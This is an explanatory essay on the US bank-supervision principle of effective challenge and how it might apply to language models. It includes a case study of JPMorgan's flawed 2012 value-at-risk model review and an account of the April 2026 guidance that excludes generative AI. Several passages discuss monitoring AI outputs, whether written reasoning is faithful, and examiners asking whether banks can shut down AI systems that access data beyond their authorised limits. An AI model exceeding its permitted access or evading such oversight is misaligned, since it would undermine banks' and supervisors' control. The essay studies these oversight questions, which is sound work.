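# Effective challenge, a bank supervision doctrine, applied to language model reasoning

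## What effective challenge means and what it would mean for a language model

Effective challenge is a principle of bank supervision in the United States. When a bank relies on a mathematical model, say to price a bond or decide who gets a loan, people other than the model's builders should examine it critically. They should know enough to find its faults and have enough standing to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the principle on 4 April 2011. Their joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is numbered SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and OCC 2011-12 at the OCC. It replaced a narrower OCC bulletin, *Model Validation* (2000), which dealt only with checking models and asked for checkers as independent as possible of the builders.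 The 2011 guidance stood until April 2026, when the agencies issued new guidance that, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover generative AI.

Banks have begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written at the bank Wells Fargo, lists typical uses, which are summaries of customers' phone calls, research digests for credit memos, and first drafts of policy documents. Many language models also write out steps of reasoning along with the answer. Whether effective challenge can work on that reasoning is an open question, because the supervisors of 2011 had something quite different in mind.

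### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve and OCC define a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. One component brings in data and assumptions, a second does the calculation, and a third turns the result into a report that a manager can use. The inputs can be entirely expert judgment, as long as the output is a number. In a footnote, the agencies add that more qualitative approaches fall outside the guidance but should still have a rigorous control process.

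A simple credit scoring model is an easy case for effective challenge. It multiplies each fact about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Anyone with the formula can see what each fact contributed.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rest on wrong or misused model outputs. The agencies trace it to errors in the model, which can enter anywhere from the choice of theory to the computer code, and to misuse of a sound model, such as applying a score built on salaried homeowners to self-employed tenants. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), counts misunderstanding of a model's limits as part of the same problem. Mark Levonian, then the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, thought misuse and weak governance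 were behind many of the model problems of those years, which he compared in the OCC's announcement (2011) to car accidents, most of which are the drivers' fault.

Model risk grows with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of the decisions that depend on it. All four can be high for a general-purpose language model. The Federal Reserve and OCC also tell banks to look at risk across models, because models that share an assumption or a data source can fail together. They accept that even skilled modelling and thorough checking cannot eliminate model risk, so they say banks should also limit how staff use a model and supplement its results with other information.

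### The three conditions

The Federal Reserve and OCC define effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". Under this definition, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw and documents it correctly, but brings about no change, has not supplied effective challenge. The agencies say it depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence, and they give a reason for each.

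Incentives come first because a person who built a model, or whose pay depends on it, has little reason to look hard for its faults. The agencies expect the incentive to be stronger where the bank separates challengers from developers, and where pay and corporate culture reward criticism. They treat independence as a way to strengthen this incentive, "not an end in itself", and would judge it more by what reviewers do than by reporting lines. Developers may therefore do some of the checking where they are best placed to do it, as long as an independent party reviews that work critically and runs more tests.

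Competence matters because analyzing a model takes technical knowledge and modelling skill. The agencies also ask for familiarity with the line of business and the bank's intended use of the model. A good statistician who has never seen a loan file may miss that a variable means something different in practice. The developer can help here, but the agencies warn validators not to rely on a developer as an objective or sole source of information about the model's quality. That warning is relevant to language models because their written reasoning comes from the system being examined.

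Without influence, the other two may have no effect. The Federal Reserve and OCC say influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior management. Validators should be able to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. The agencies say evidence of influence may include "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, as a result of validation.

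This test is good because an outsider can apply it using records, without relying on anyone's account of the bank's culture. But it is coarse, because a bank with excellent models would have few changes to show, and a bank could also make many trivial ones.

Some banks are so small that model builders and checkers report to the same person. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners that the agency withdrew in 2026, says such a bank might send disagreements between the two groups to a management committee, which settles them by a vote from which that person typically abstains. The handbook also treats "effective challenge" as a synonym of "credible challenge", a phrase supervisors use for directors' questioning of management.

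Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists giving only their own views, read the three conditions strictly in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They call effective challenge an adversarial process rather than a document review, and hold that losing any one condition destroys its value. The 2011 wording is milder: without influence, challenge "may fail to be effective." The strict reading seems right about influence, since the definition itself requires changes. It is less obviously right about incentives, because the agencies let interested parties do part of the work, which would make little sense if a stake in the result made their findings worthless.

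### Why challenge from users falls short

People who use a model every day know the business and notice when a result is odd. The Federal Reserve and OCC welcome their questions, which can force developers to explain and justify a design, but do not consider those questions sufficient.

Users may challenge a model only weakly if it hardly affects their own results, if a change might hurt their business line, or if they regard change in general as expensive. Their challenges also tend to be incomplete, because they focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay, and they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume will complain when a credit model rejects a customer who looks sound, but has no similar reason to complain when it approves one who looks risky. Someone who read only these complaints would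 think the model was too strict, even if it were far too lax.

The agencies also warn that users may conclude that model risk is low simply because decisions made with the model have turned out well for the bank so far. They therefore advise banks to weigh the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from outside the business line.

### The parts of validation

Banks put effective challenge into practice mainly through validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected and is fit for its use. Validation begins before a bank starts using the model and continues while the model is in use, with a review at least once a year under the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve and OCC divide validation into three parts.

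To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators judge whether the model's design, assumptions and data are well founded, whatever its results have been. For a credit score, they would read the documentation and ask why the developers chose these variables and rejected others. They would check whether the applicants in the data resemble the bank's own, and compare the method with alternatives. They would also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and watching the output. If a trivial difference in income changes the score a lot, the model may be unstable.

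Ongoing monitoring covers the model in use. Customers, markets and data feeds change, so validators verify that inputs are still accurate. They also check that nobody has altered the code without approval, and they compare the model with a benchmark, usually another model or an outside data source. Close agreement counts in the model's favour, but two models can agree because they share a mistake, and the agencies caution against "a false degree of comfort".

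Monitoring also includes overrides, where a user ignores, alters or reverses the model's output. The agencies treat each override as a sign that the model has limits or is not working as intended in some respect. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve on the model's output, the model probably needs rebuilding.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. A bank would count how many borrowers in each score band from that period later defaulted. A single default by a high-scoring borrower is almost no evidence against the model, since even a good model predicts a few defaults in that group. The purpose, in the agencies' words, is "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

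Sometimes a bank can't fully compare a model's output with what actually happened. The OCC gives the example of software that flags possible money laundering, where no one knows how much laundering took place. Banks instead check how many of the flagged transactions deserved flagging, and examine a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many suspicious cases the software missed. A bank that uses a language model to summarise phone calls is in much the same position. No later event reveals which summaries were wrong, so someone has to check them against the calls.

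### How a language model produces an answer

A language model also consists of numerical weights, but it has billions of them, and none has a label such as "missed payments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training produces these weights. Developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples instead of writing instructions for each task, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In a further stage of training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

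To answer a question, the trained model takes the text so far and calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text it generates by this same process, before or with its answer. Developers have trained recent models to write out their reasoning at length, because this lets a model break a problem into parts and build on what it has already written. The training has brought large gains in mathematics and coding.

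The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle, using responses adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube and then defended this line by line, claiming, for example, that sugar is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the correct answer, the coffee bean.

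A reviewer who graded only the reasoning in the two texts might well have preferred the wrong answer, the sugar cube, because it came with a tidy justification for every line. The reasoning for the right answer included a muddled step, in which the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" for a reason that counts against them. The reviewer also cannot assume that the steps produced the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness and test by experiment.

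A language model is harder to validate than a credit score in every respect. Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to evaluate because there is no short equation to read. The OCC acknowledged in 2021 that this evaluation may be difficult for AI because the underlying logic may not be transparent. It also observed that AI outputs are "not always quantitative", so a system that produces prose may not fit a definition of "model" that requires a number. The OCC's position at the time was that how a bank uses an AI system matters more than whether the system is called a model, and that the bank should manage the risk accordingly.

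Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the practical problems. Users can phrase the same request in countless ways, and output quality varies with the phrasing. Because generation involves randomness, a validator may be unable to reproduce an output exactly. There is no simple measure of a summary's quality, so the bank needs either specially designed metrics or people to grade samples, which is expensive. Errors can also be subtle, as when a summary gets the trend right but the financial figures badly wrong.

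The model often comes from an outside company that discloses little about how it was made. Banks already had this problem with other vendor models, and the Federal Reserve and OCC told them to ask the seller for evidence about design and testing, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and their own outcomes where they cannot inspect the model. That advice carries over fairly well to language models, since a validator can reword a question and see whether the answer changes, or give it to a second model, without access to the weights. But the seller's evidence may be thin, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how developers build and evaluate most advanced models.

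### Challenging a system and challenging an answer

All the validation work in the 2011 guidance is model-level challenge, which means examining a system as a whole, before and during its use. Much of the human oversight of language models is output-level challenge, in which a person examines a single answer and the reasoning given for it. For example, an employee may have to approve each AI-written credit memo before it goes out. Bankers and AI developers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop".

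Good validation of a language model is no evidence that employees catch its bad outputs, and careful approval of individual outputs does not establish whether the model is fit for the job. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 20 of them contain a wrong figure. Validators who grade a large enough random sample can estimate the error rate at about 2 percent, and the bank can decide whether that is tolerable for the purpose, but the validators will not have found most of the 20. An employee who approves summaries one at a time must pick out the bad ones among hundreds of sound ones, and may do it well or badly without ever learning the error rate.

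Supervisors wrote the doctrine for the first task, and its three conditions apply differently to the second. The person who approves answers often also uses them, so the review has the weaknesses of user challenge. The loan officer will read an unfavourable memo with more suspicion than a favourable one. The reviewer also needs different competence. Statistical skill helps little with a single memo; the reviewer needs to know the borrower and the business, and to have time to check the figures against their source.

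A reviewer with the power to reject a language model's answer has complete influence over that answer but none over the next one, which the same model will produce in the same way. Unless someone keeps a record, reviewers will correct the same fault again and again. The old rule about overrides connects challenging individual answers to changing the model. If the bank records every rejection and correction, and someone with authority over the model studies the pattern, challenging individual answers starts to produce the kind of change the agencies wanted to see.

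Few banks seem to measure whether their reviewers catch errors. A Risk Benchmarking survey, which WatersTechnology reported in *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, found that only one bank in five uses tools to formally monitor how well its human checks on generative AI work. Four of the six globally important banks that responded do so, tracking measures such as how many errors reviewers detect and how often they escalate a case. Others rely on judgment. The sample of large banks is very small, and the banks described their own practice, which if anything probably makes them look better.

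Written reasoning might make output-level challenge more than a formality. A loan officer who receives only a score of 640 can accept or override it but has nothing specific to dispute. With a memo that sets out its steps, the officer can look up a figure or question an inference. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers use this opportunity well and whether the steps deserve their attention.

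Challenge can also come too late when a model acts as well as writes. Nagaraj and Lee study AI agents, systems that can move funds or change records on their own, and consider model risk management the right framework for them. They prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, such as making the agent unable to take the dangerous action. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is false when a bank holds a payment until a person approves it, so the quality of that person's challenge still matters.

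## The review of JPMorgan's value-at-risk model in 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that a small team traded from London. In January, when the 2011 guidance had been in force for almost ten months, the bank had switched to a new model for measuring the risk of those trades. Reviewers from outside the trading team had examined the model before the switch, recorded several faults and approved it anyway.

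Most of what is public about the review comes from the bank's Management Task Force, which reported in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer report in March. The bank was investigating itself, and JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, that regulators might see the facts differently. But the task force's findings on the model review are mostly admissions against the bank's interest, which makes them easier to believe.

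### A breached limit and a new model

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a period such as one day, except in the worst cases. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95 percent level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty.

The London team belonged to the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invests deposits the bank has not lent out. The team's portfolio included credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. The bank described the trades as a hedge. One trader, Bruno Iksil, built positions so large that he became known as the London Whale.

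Banks set limits on VaR, so a trader who reaches the limit has to stop adding risk or get the limit raised. In mid-January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row, according to the Senate subcommittee. Senior managers raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They expected the breaches to stop after that because a new model was about to produce a lower VaR for the same trades.

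Work on that model had begun in 2011, before the breach. The Chief Investment Office gave the job to a mathematician in London who had built analytical models at an earlier employer. The task force, as quoted by the project management consultancy Calleam, found that the mathematician had never developed or implemented a VaR model and had asked for more support than the bank provided. The modeler also reported to a trader on the team whose risk the model would measure.

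### What the reviewers found and let pass

The bank's Model Review Group was responsible for challenging the model. According to *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013), the group found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The group said this process should be automated.

The reviewers also found a flaw in how the model priced illiquid tranches, which are slices of a credit portfolio that seldom trade. The model reused the previous day's price when it should have estimated a new one from similar tranches that did trade. The unchanging prices lowered the model's estimate of volatility, or how much prices move, and so made the tranches look less risky. The reviewers asked for a correction here too, but they approved the model without waiting for either change.

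The task force also found that the reviewers required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely enough. They also did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's. They reasoned that a comparison was unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. This assumed the greater accuracy that the review was supposed to establish. A comparison would not have proved which model was right, but someone would have had to explain why the same trades now looked half as risky.

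Bank policy was partly to blame. In the passage in Calleam, the task force said the review rules were based on the assumption that any unit submitting a model had the robust systems of the bank's client-facing businesses. The Chief Investment Office lacked such systems.

The traders wanted the approval soon. On 23 January, the trader to whom the modeler reported wrote in an e-mail that the modeler should "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force as saying there is "some evidence" that the reviewers sped up their work in response.

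The Chief Investment Office adopted the new model on 30 January. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), a Yale case study of the bank's risk limits, reports that VaR halved, apparently immediately. The Senate subcommittee reports that it fell from $132 million to $66 million.

### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

After the losses, the Model Review Group reexamined the model and found further errors. The best known was in a spreadsheet that calculated percentage changes in hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default over a given period. The modeler meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates. Kwak quotes the task force as saying that the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average".

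Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The change is 10 and the average is 105, so the correct figure is 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet would divide by the sum instead, giving 10/210, or 4.8 percent. If the rate then falls from 110 to 104, the correct figure is −6/107, or −5.6 percent, but the spreadsheet would give −6/214, or −2.8 percent. The error halves every change because the sum of two numbers is twice their average.

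Volatility is usually measured as the standard deviation of such changes. Halving every change halves the standard deviation, and in a simple VaR model that halves VaR as well. If a $1 billion position has a daily volatility of 2 percent and its daily changes follow a normal distribution, its one-day VaR at the 95 percent level is 1.645 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or about $33 million. With volatility wrongly measured at 1 percent, the model would give about $16 million. A VaR limit of $33 million would then allow a trader to hold $2 billion of the position instead of $1 billion.

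This one formula may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million. The task force judged that the error "likely" muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered VaR, but it could not tell how much the error lowered VaR or whether it affected every instrument. The new model also used a different method from the old one and had the flaw in the pricing of illiquid tranches. Some of the drop may have been legitimate.

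The error was easy to understand, and anyone who opened the spreadsheet, clicked on the cell and worked one example by hand could have found it in a few minutes. Language model developers sometimes present written reasoning as a safeguard because people can read it. This formula was at least as readable, but that did not help because nobody with a reason to check it did so in time.

If the mistake in the formula was already there in January, the review before approval missed it. But the task force found that staff often changed formulas and code while the model was in use, so the mistake may have come later, when only continued monitoring could have caught it. The bank did little monitoring. It left the modeler to run the model, and the promised automation never happened because nobody followed up on it.

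### Discovery and losses

The portfolio kept growing after the switch. VaR was only one of several measures that managers used, and others showed trouble. Metrick writes that the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk metrics and limits in the first quarter. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the Chief Investment Office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April.

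On 22 March the portfolio breached a limit on how much it could lose from a 10 percent rise in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, learned of this the next day and ordered the team to stop trading. By then the positions were too big to sell quickly without moving the market against the bank.

On 10 May JPMorgan told investors that it had lost about $2 billion and had gone back to the old VaR model. Under the old model, the Chief Investment Office's average VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, compared with the $67 million the bank had announced in April. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million, after the task force found evidence that the traders had not valued their positions in good faith. Losses eventually passed $6 billion, and the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in fines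 to US and UK authorities.

A better review might have prevented less of this than the story of the spreadsheet suggests. A correct model would have kept reported VaR near or above its limit, and someone would have had to approve each increase in risk or order the traders to cut back. But managers had already raised the VaR limit once, and they were tolerating breaches of other limits that did not depend on the faulty model.

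### Which condition failed

Of the three conditions for effective challenge, influence failed most clearly. The Model Review Group identified the manual process and the pricing flaw before approval, so its critical analysis worked on those two points, but its findings did not lead to changes. The reviewers could have withheld approval until the Chief Investment Office fixed the problems, or allowed the model to be used only alongside the old one. Instead, they accepted a promise to fix the problems and had no process for checking whether anyone kept it.

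Incentives were weak too. The reviewers did not work for the traders, but the traders were able to put pressure on them. Everyone closer to the model had a reason to favour its results. The modeler reported to a trader, the traders wanted room under the limit, and the senior managers needed to clear a breach. The Chief Investment Office's own risk managers might have pushed back, but the task force found that they saw themselves more as consumers of the model than as people responsible for it.

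Kwak argues that if the mistake had doubled the volatility estimate instead of halving it, VaR would have risen sharply, the traders would have hit their risk limits, and the bank's quantitative staff would have examined the model to find out why. No one on the trading side has a reason to complain about errors that lower VaR. Kwak therefore expects banks to underestimate VaR systematically, but acknowledges that nobody knows by how much.

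The first half of this argument is convincing, and it fits the 2011 guidance's warning that users seldom question results that benefit them. The conclusion is less certain, because banks also have some reason to overestimate VaR. Supervisors count the days on which a bank's losses exceed its VaR and can demand more capital if there are too many. One would need data from many banks to know which pressure is usually stronger.

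The reviewers' competence is harder to judge. The person who built the model lacked experience with VaR, but good reviewers are supposed to compensate for that. The reviewers knew enough to spot the tranche flaw, which takes more expertise than checking a division. They may have missed the simpler error, if it was there, because the review policy did not require them to test how the spreadsheets worked in practice.

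The board's remedies suggest that it saw a similar mix of problems. According to JPMorgan Chase, its board review committee recommended telling management more clearly what it expected of the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff, which nearly restates the three conditions. The committee also asked for more systematic reports to directors on model approvals and significant model risk, and wanted the directors on the risk committee to have a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer. These changes give challengers someone to appeal to above the business line, but they don't guarantee that anyone will check the arithmetic.

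### How much one failure can show

The JPMorgan case can show how challenge fails but not how often, because it comes from a very biased sample. When validators catch a bad formula before a bank uses it, they write a memo and the bank corrects the spreadsheet, but when they miss one and the bank loses billions, the Senate investigates. If validators across the industry caught 95 of every 100 serious flaws, outsiders would hear only about some of the other five, and they would hear much the same kind of story if validators caught just 50.

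Little systematic evidence on that second question seems to be public. Banks keep their validation reports confidential, and supervisors do the same with their examination results. There is also no obvious comparison group, because supervisors expect every large bank to validate its models. A researcher who found that validated models performed well would not know how they would have performed without validation. Counting the changes that validators prompt would not show whether the models got better.

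A bank could, in principle, get better evidence by running the original and corrected versions of a model side by side to see which forecasts better. It could also plant known errors in a model and count how many its validators find, as researchers have done with people reviewing AI output. Without results like these, the case for validation in banks rests mostly on reasoning and professional experience, so people applying the doctrine to language models can't assume that its long use in banks has proved it works.

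## The April 2026 US guidance that kept effective challenge and left out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The new text is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The agencies say they drew on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They give no figures on how often validators find flaws, so that gap in the evidence remains. They kept effective challenge but excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions.

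### The two definitions compared

The Federal Reserve and OCC now define effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes" at every stage of a model's life. Most phrases differ slightly from the 2011 wording.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | "objective, informed parties" | "objective experts" |
| What they do | Find the model's limitations and assumptions | Evaluate model risk |
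| What must follow | "produce appropriate changes" | "effect appropriate changes" |
| When | Not part of the definition | From development to ongoing monitoring |
| Why they look hard | Incentives, which come from separation, pay and culture | Enough independence "to maintain objectivity" |
| What they know | Technical knowledge, modelling skill, familiarity with the business | "appropriate expertise" |
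| Why anyone listens | Explicit authority, stature, support from senior management | "organizational standing and influence" |

The biggest change concerns incentives. The 2026 text does not mention pay or culture, and the purpose of independence is now to keep reviewers objective rather than to give them a reason to look for faults. But suppose an employee checks 200 AI-written summaries a day, has no stake in the model and earns the same whether or not they find errors. That employee is independent enough to be objective, but has little reason to read the 150th summary as closely as the first. The guidance mentions incentives only once, when it gives misaligned incentives between developers and validators as an example of a conflict of interest.

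Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, says the guidance emphasises the quality of the review more than strict organisational independence. That is a fair reading, since the agencies now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text also put what reviewers do ahead of reporting lines, so the change is smaller than it may seem.

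The agencies also no longer express doubts about users, and they describe users' questions and feedback only as helpful. This loss matters for language models because the users themselves often approve the answers.

The definition now explicitly includes influence, but the guidance no longer includes the best way to check for it, which is to look for changes that resulted from validation. The 2026 text comes closest when it remarks that documentation can help a bank track recommendations and responses. Such tracking might have helped at JPMorgan, where nobody followed up on the reviewers' requests, but the agencies mention it only as an example of what good records can do.

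### A narrower text with less force

A model now has to be a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach". The word "complex" is new. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a free-standing spreadsheet that only adds up exposures, and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still have counted, even though it ran on spreadsheets, because it applied statistical theory.

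Banks should match their effort to a model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the output for). A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that does not. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. This leaves reviewers more time for the models that could do the most damage. However, the initial judgment of whether a model is material may get much less scrutiny than the model would have received if the bank had considered it material.

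The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller ones may still need it if they have many complex models or unusual activities.

The agencies have relaxed the timing of validation too. The 2011 text called for a review at least once a year, but the new one lets the frequency vary with the model. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model earlier if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls, such as limits on use.

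Perhaps the most important sentence for influence is the agencies' statement that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies still reserve the right to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

This probably makes a validator's job harder. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could previously tell its owners that examiners would object to its use. That argument is now much weaker, so the validator has to rely more on management's wish to avoid losses. The 2011 text was also guidance, but banks had reason to take it seriously. American Banker's opinion essay *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that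 the text was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

One change makes challenge easier to apply to AI. The guidance now says that validators judging conceptual soundness may find it more practical to compare a model with others, or to use interpretability measures, which estimate what its output depends on, than to evaluate its theory. Suppose a lender's model combines 300 variables through thousands of small decision trees. A validator can't check a theory behind all of that, but can shuffle the income figures among applicants and run the model again. If its predictions get much worse, the model relies heavily on income. If they hardly change, it makes little use of income or can get the same information from other variables.

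A language model's written reasoning gives reasons for an answer, but it comes from the system under review, whereas the validator runs the shuffling test. This difference is important when considering the reasoning as an interpretability measure. The agencies do not repeat their 2011 warning about shared mistakes next to the new advice on comparison with other models, although they do tell banks to consider data and assumptions that several models have in common.

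### What footnote 3 excludes

A footnote to the definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI. The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool or system that the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults but not to a language model that summarises customers' phone calls.

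The summarising model might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote's exclusion, because it produces prose. The exclusion matters more when a language model produces a number, such as a probability of default, because a validator could otherwise have argued that the model was a complex quantitative method like any other.

The guidance covers only part of some systems. For example, a language model might extract figures from a company's accounts for use in an ordinary credit model. The guidance covers the credit model, and the agencies count the quality of its inputs as part of its risk. A careful validator will therefore want to know how often the language model copies a figure wrongly, so the language model is indirectly subject to some challenge. The agencies also do not define generative AI in the guidance, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies to, say, a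 language model that only sorts complaints into categories.

The footnote refers to risk management and governance practices in general, so a bank could decide to control a language model through its rules on information security or outside suppliers, without any validators. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) describes the footnote more narrowly, reporting that firms must rely on existing model risk practices in the meantime. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, rightly argues that banks still have to address the risks of these systems, but that obligation leaves open whether anyone independent has to examine the model.

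### The case for and against the exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion ten days after the guidance came out. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that rapidly changing technology may need a different approach. She expects banks' other governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI "in ways that will encourage ongoing innovation".

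According to an essay in American Banker, the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance because it created room for responsible innovation. The essay criticizes the agencies but accepts half of their argument. It says the 2011 guidance was built for deterministic statistical models, which always give the same output for the same input, and argues that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed careful deployment.

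The claim about poor fit is convincing, because few of the old tests suit a language model used to draft memos. The claim about slower adoption is plausible too, but neither Bowman nor the essay measures the delay, and a working review process would cause some delay. For example, a bank is better off if its validators hold back a model for three months because it produces made-up figures.

The argument also has a gap. The difficulties of fit concern particular tests, such as back-testing, while effective challenge is a principle about who examines a model and what happens to their findings, and it doesn't depend on how the model works. The agencies could have exempted language models from the tests and still applied the principle to them. Bowman does not discuss this option in her speech. A possible reply is that without suitable tests, banks would have to guess what will satisfy an examiner,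 which is the uncertainty they complained about.

Opponents object mainly to the lack of a replacement. RealClearMarkets criticizes the agencies for taking AI out of the rulebook just as banks were embedding it in lending, trading and risk management. American Banker's essay supports removing a framework that does not fit, but calls it dangerous to do so without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks "What is your effective challenge?" with no agreed standard for a good answer. Its main concern is agents that work in chains, where one agent's output is the next one's input and a mistake can spread before anyone sees it.

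Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has a related complaint about influence. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a call to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct the oversight needed for AI risks.

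Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the missing rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Banks also had some official material despite the exclusion. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes two resources that the Treasury issued in February, a lexicon of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial services, the first of six it planned. But these resources do not restore the shared expectation that someone independent, competent and influential will challenge the model, and on that point the critics have the better case.

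### What supervisors have done since

In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask the public for information "in the near future" about model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request usually comes before new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OCC and Federal Reserve staff had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. They asked whether a system could access or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. The examiners were reportedly asking only to improve their understanding.

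By October the questions had widened. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These are sensible questions about security and control, but none of those reported was about who checks a model's answers or how many errors the checkers find. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so examiners may well have asked about this too.

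State supervisors acted before the federal agencies did. In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide that gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers for sorting AI uses (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, most of them far below $30 billion in assets, so the guide is aimed at banks that the federal text largely does not address. The states' work also extends to financial technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

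On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal documents. The OCC called the framework the first guidance of its kind, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April principles already cover the rest. The framework therefore partly fills the gap that footnote 3 left, at least for the national banks and federal savings associations that the OCC supervises.

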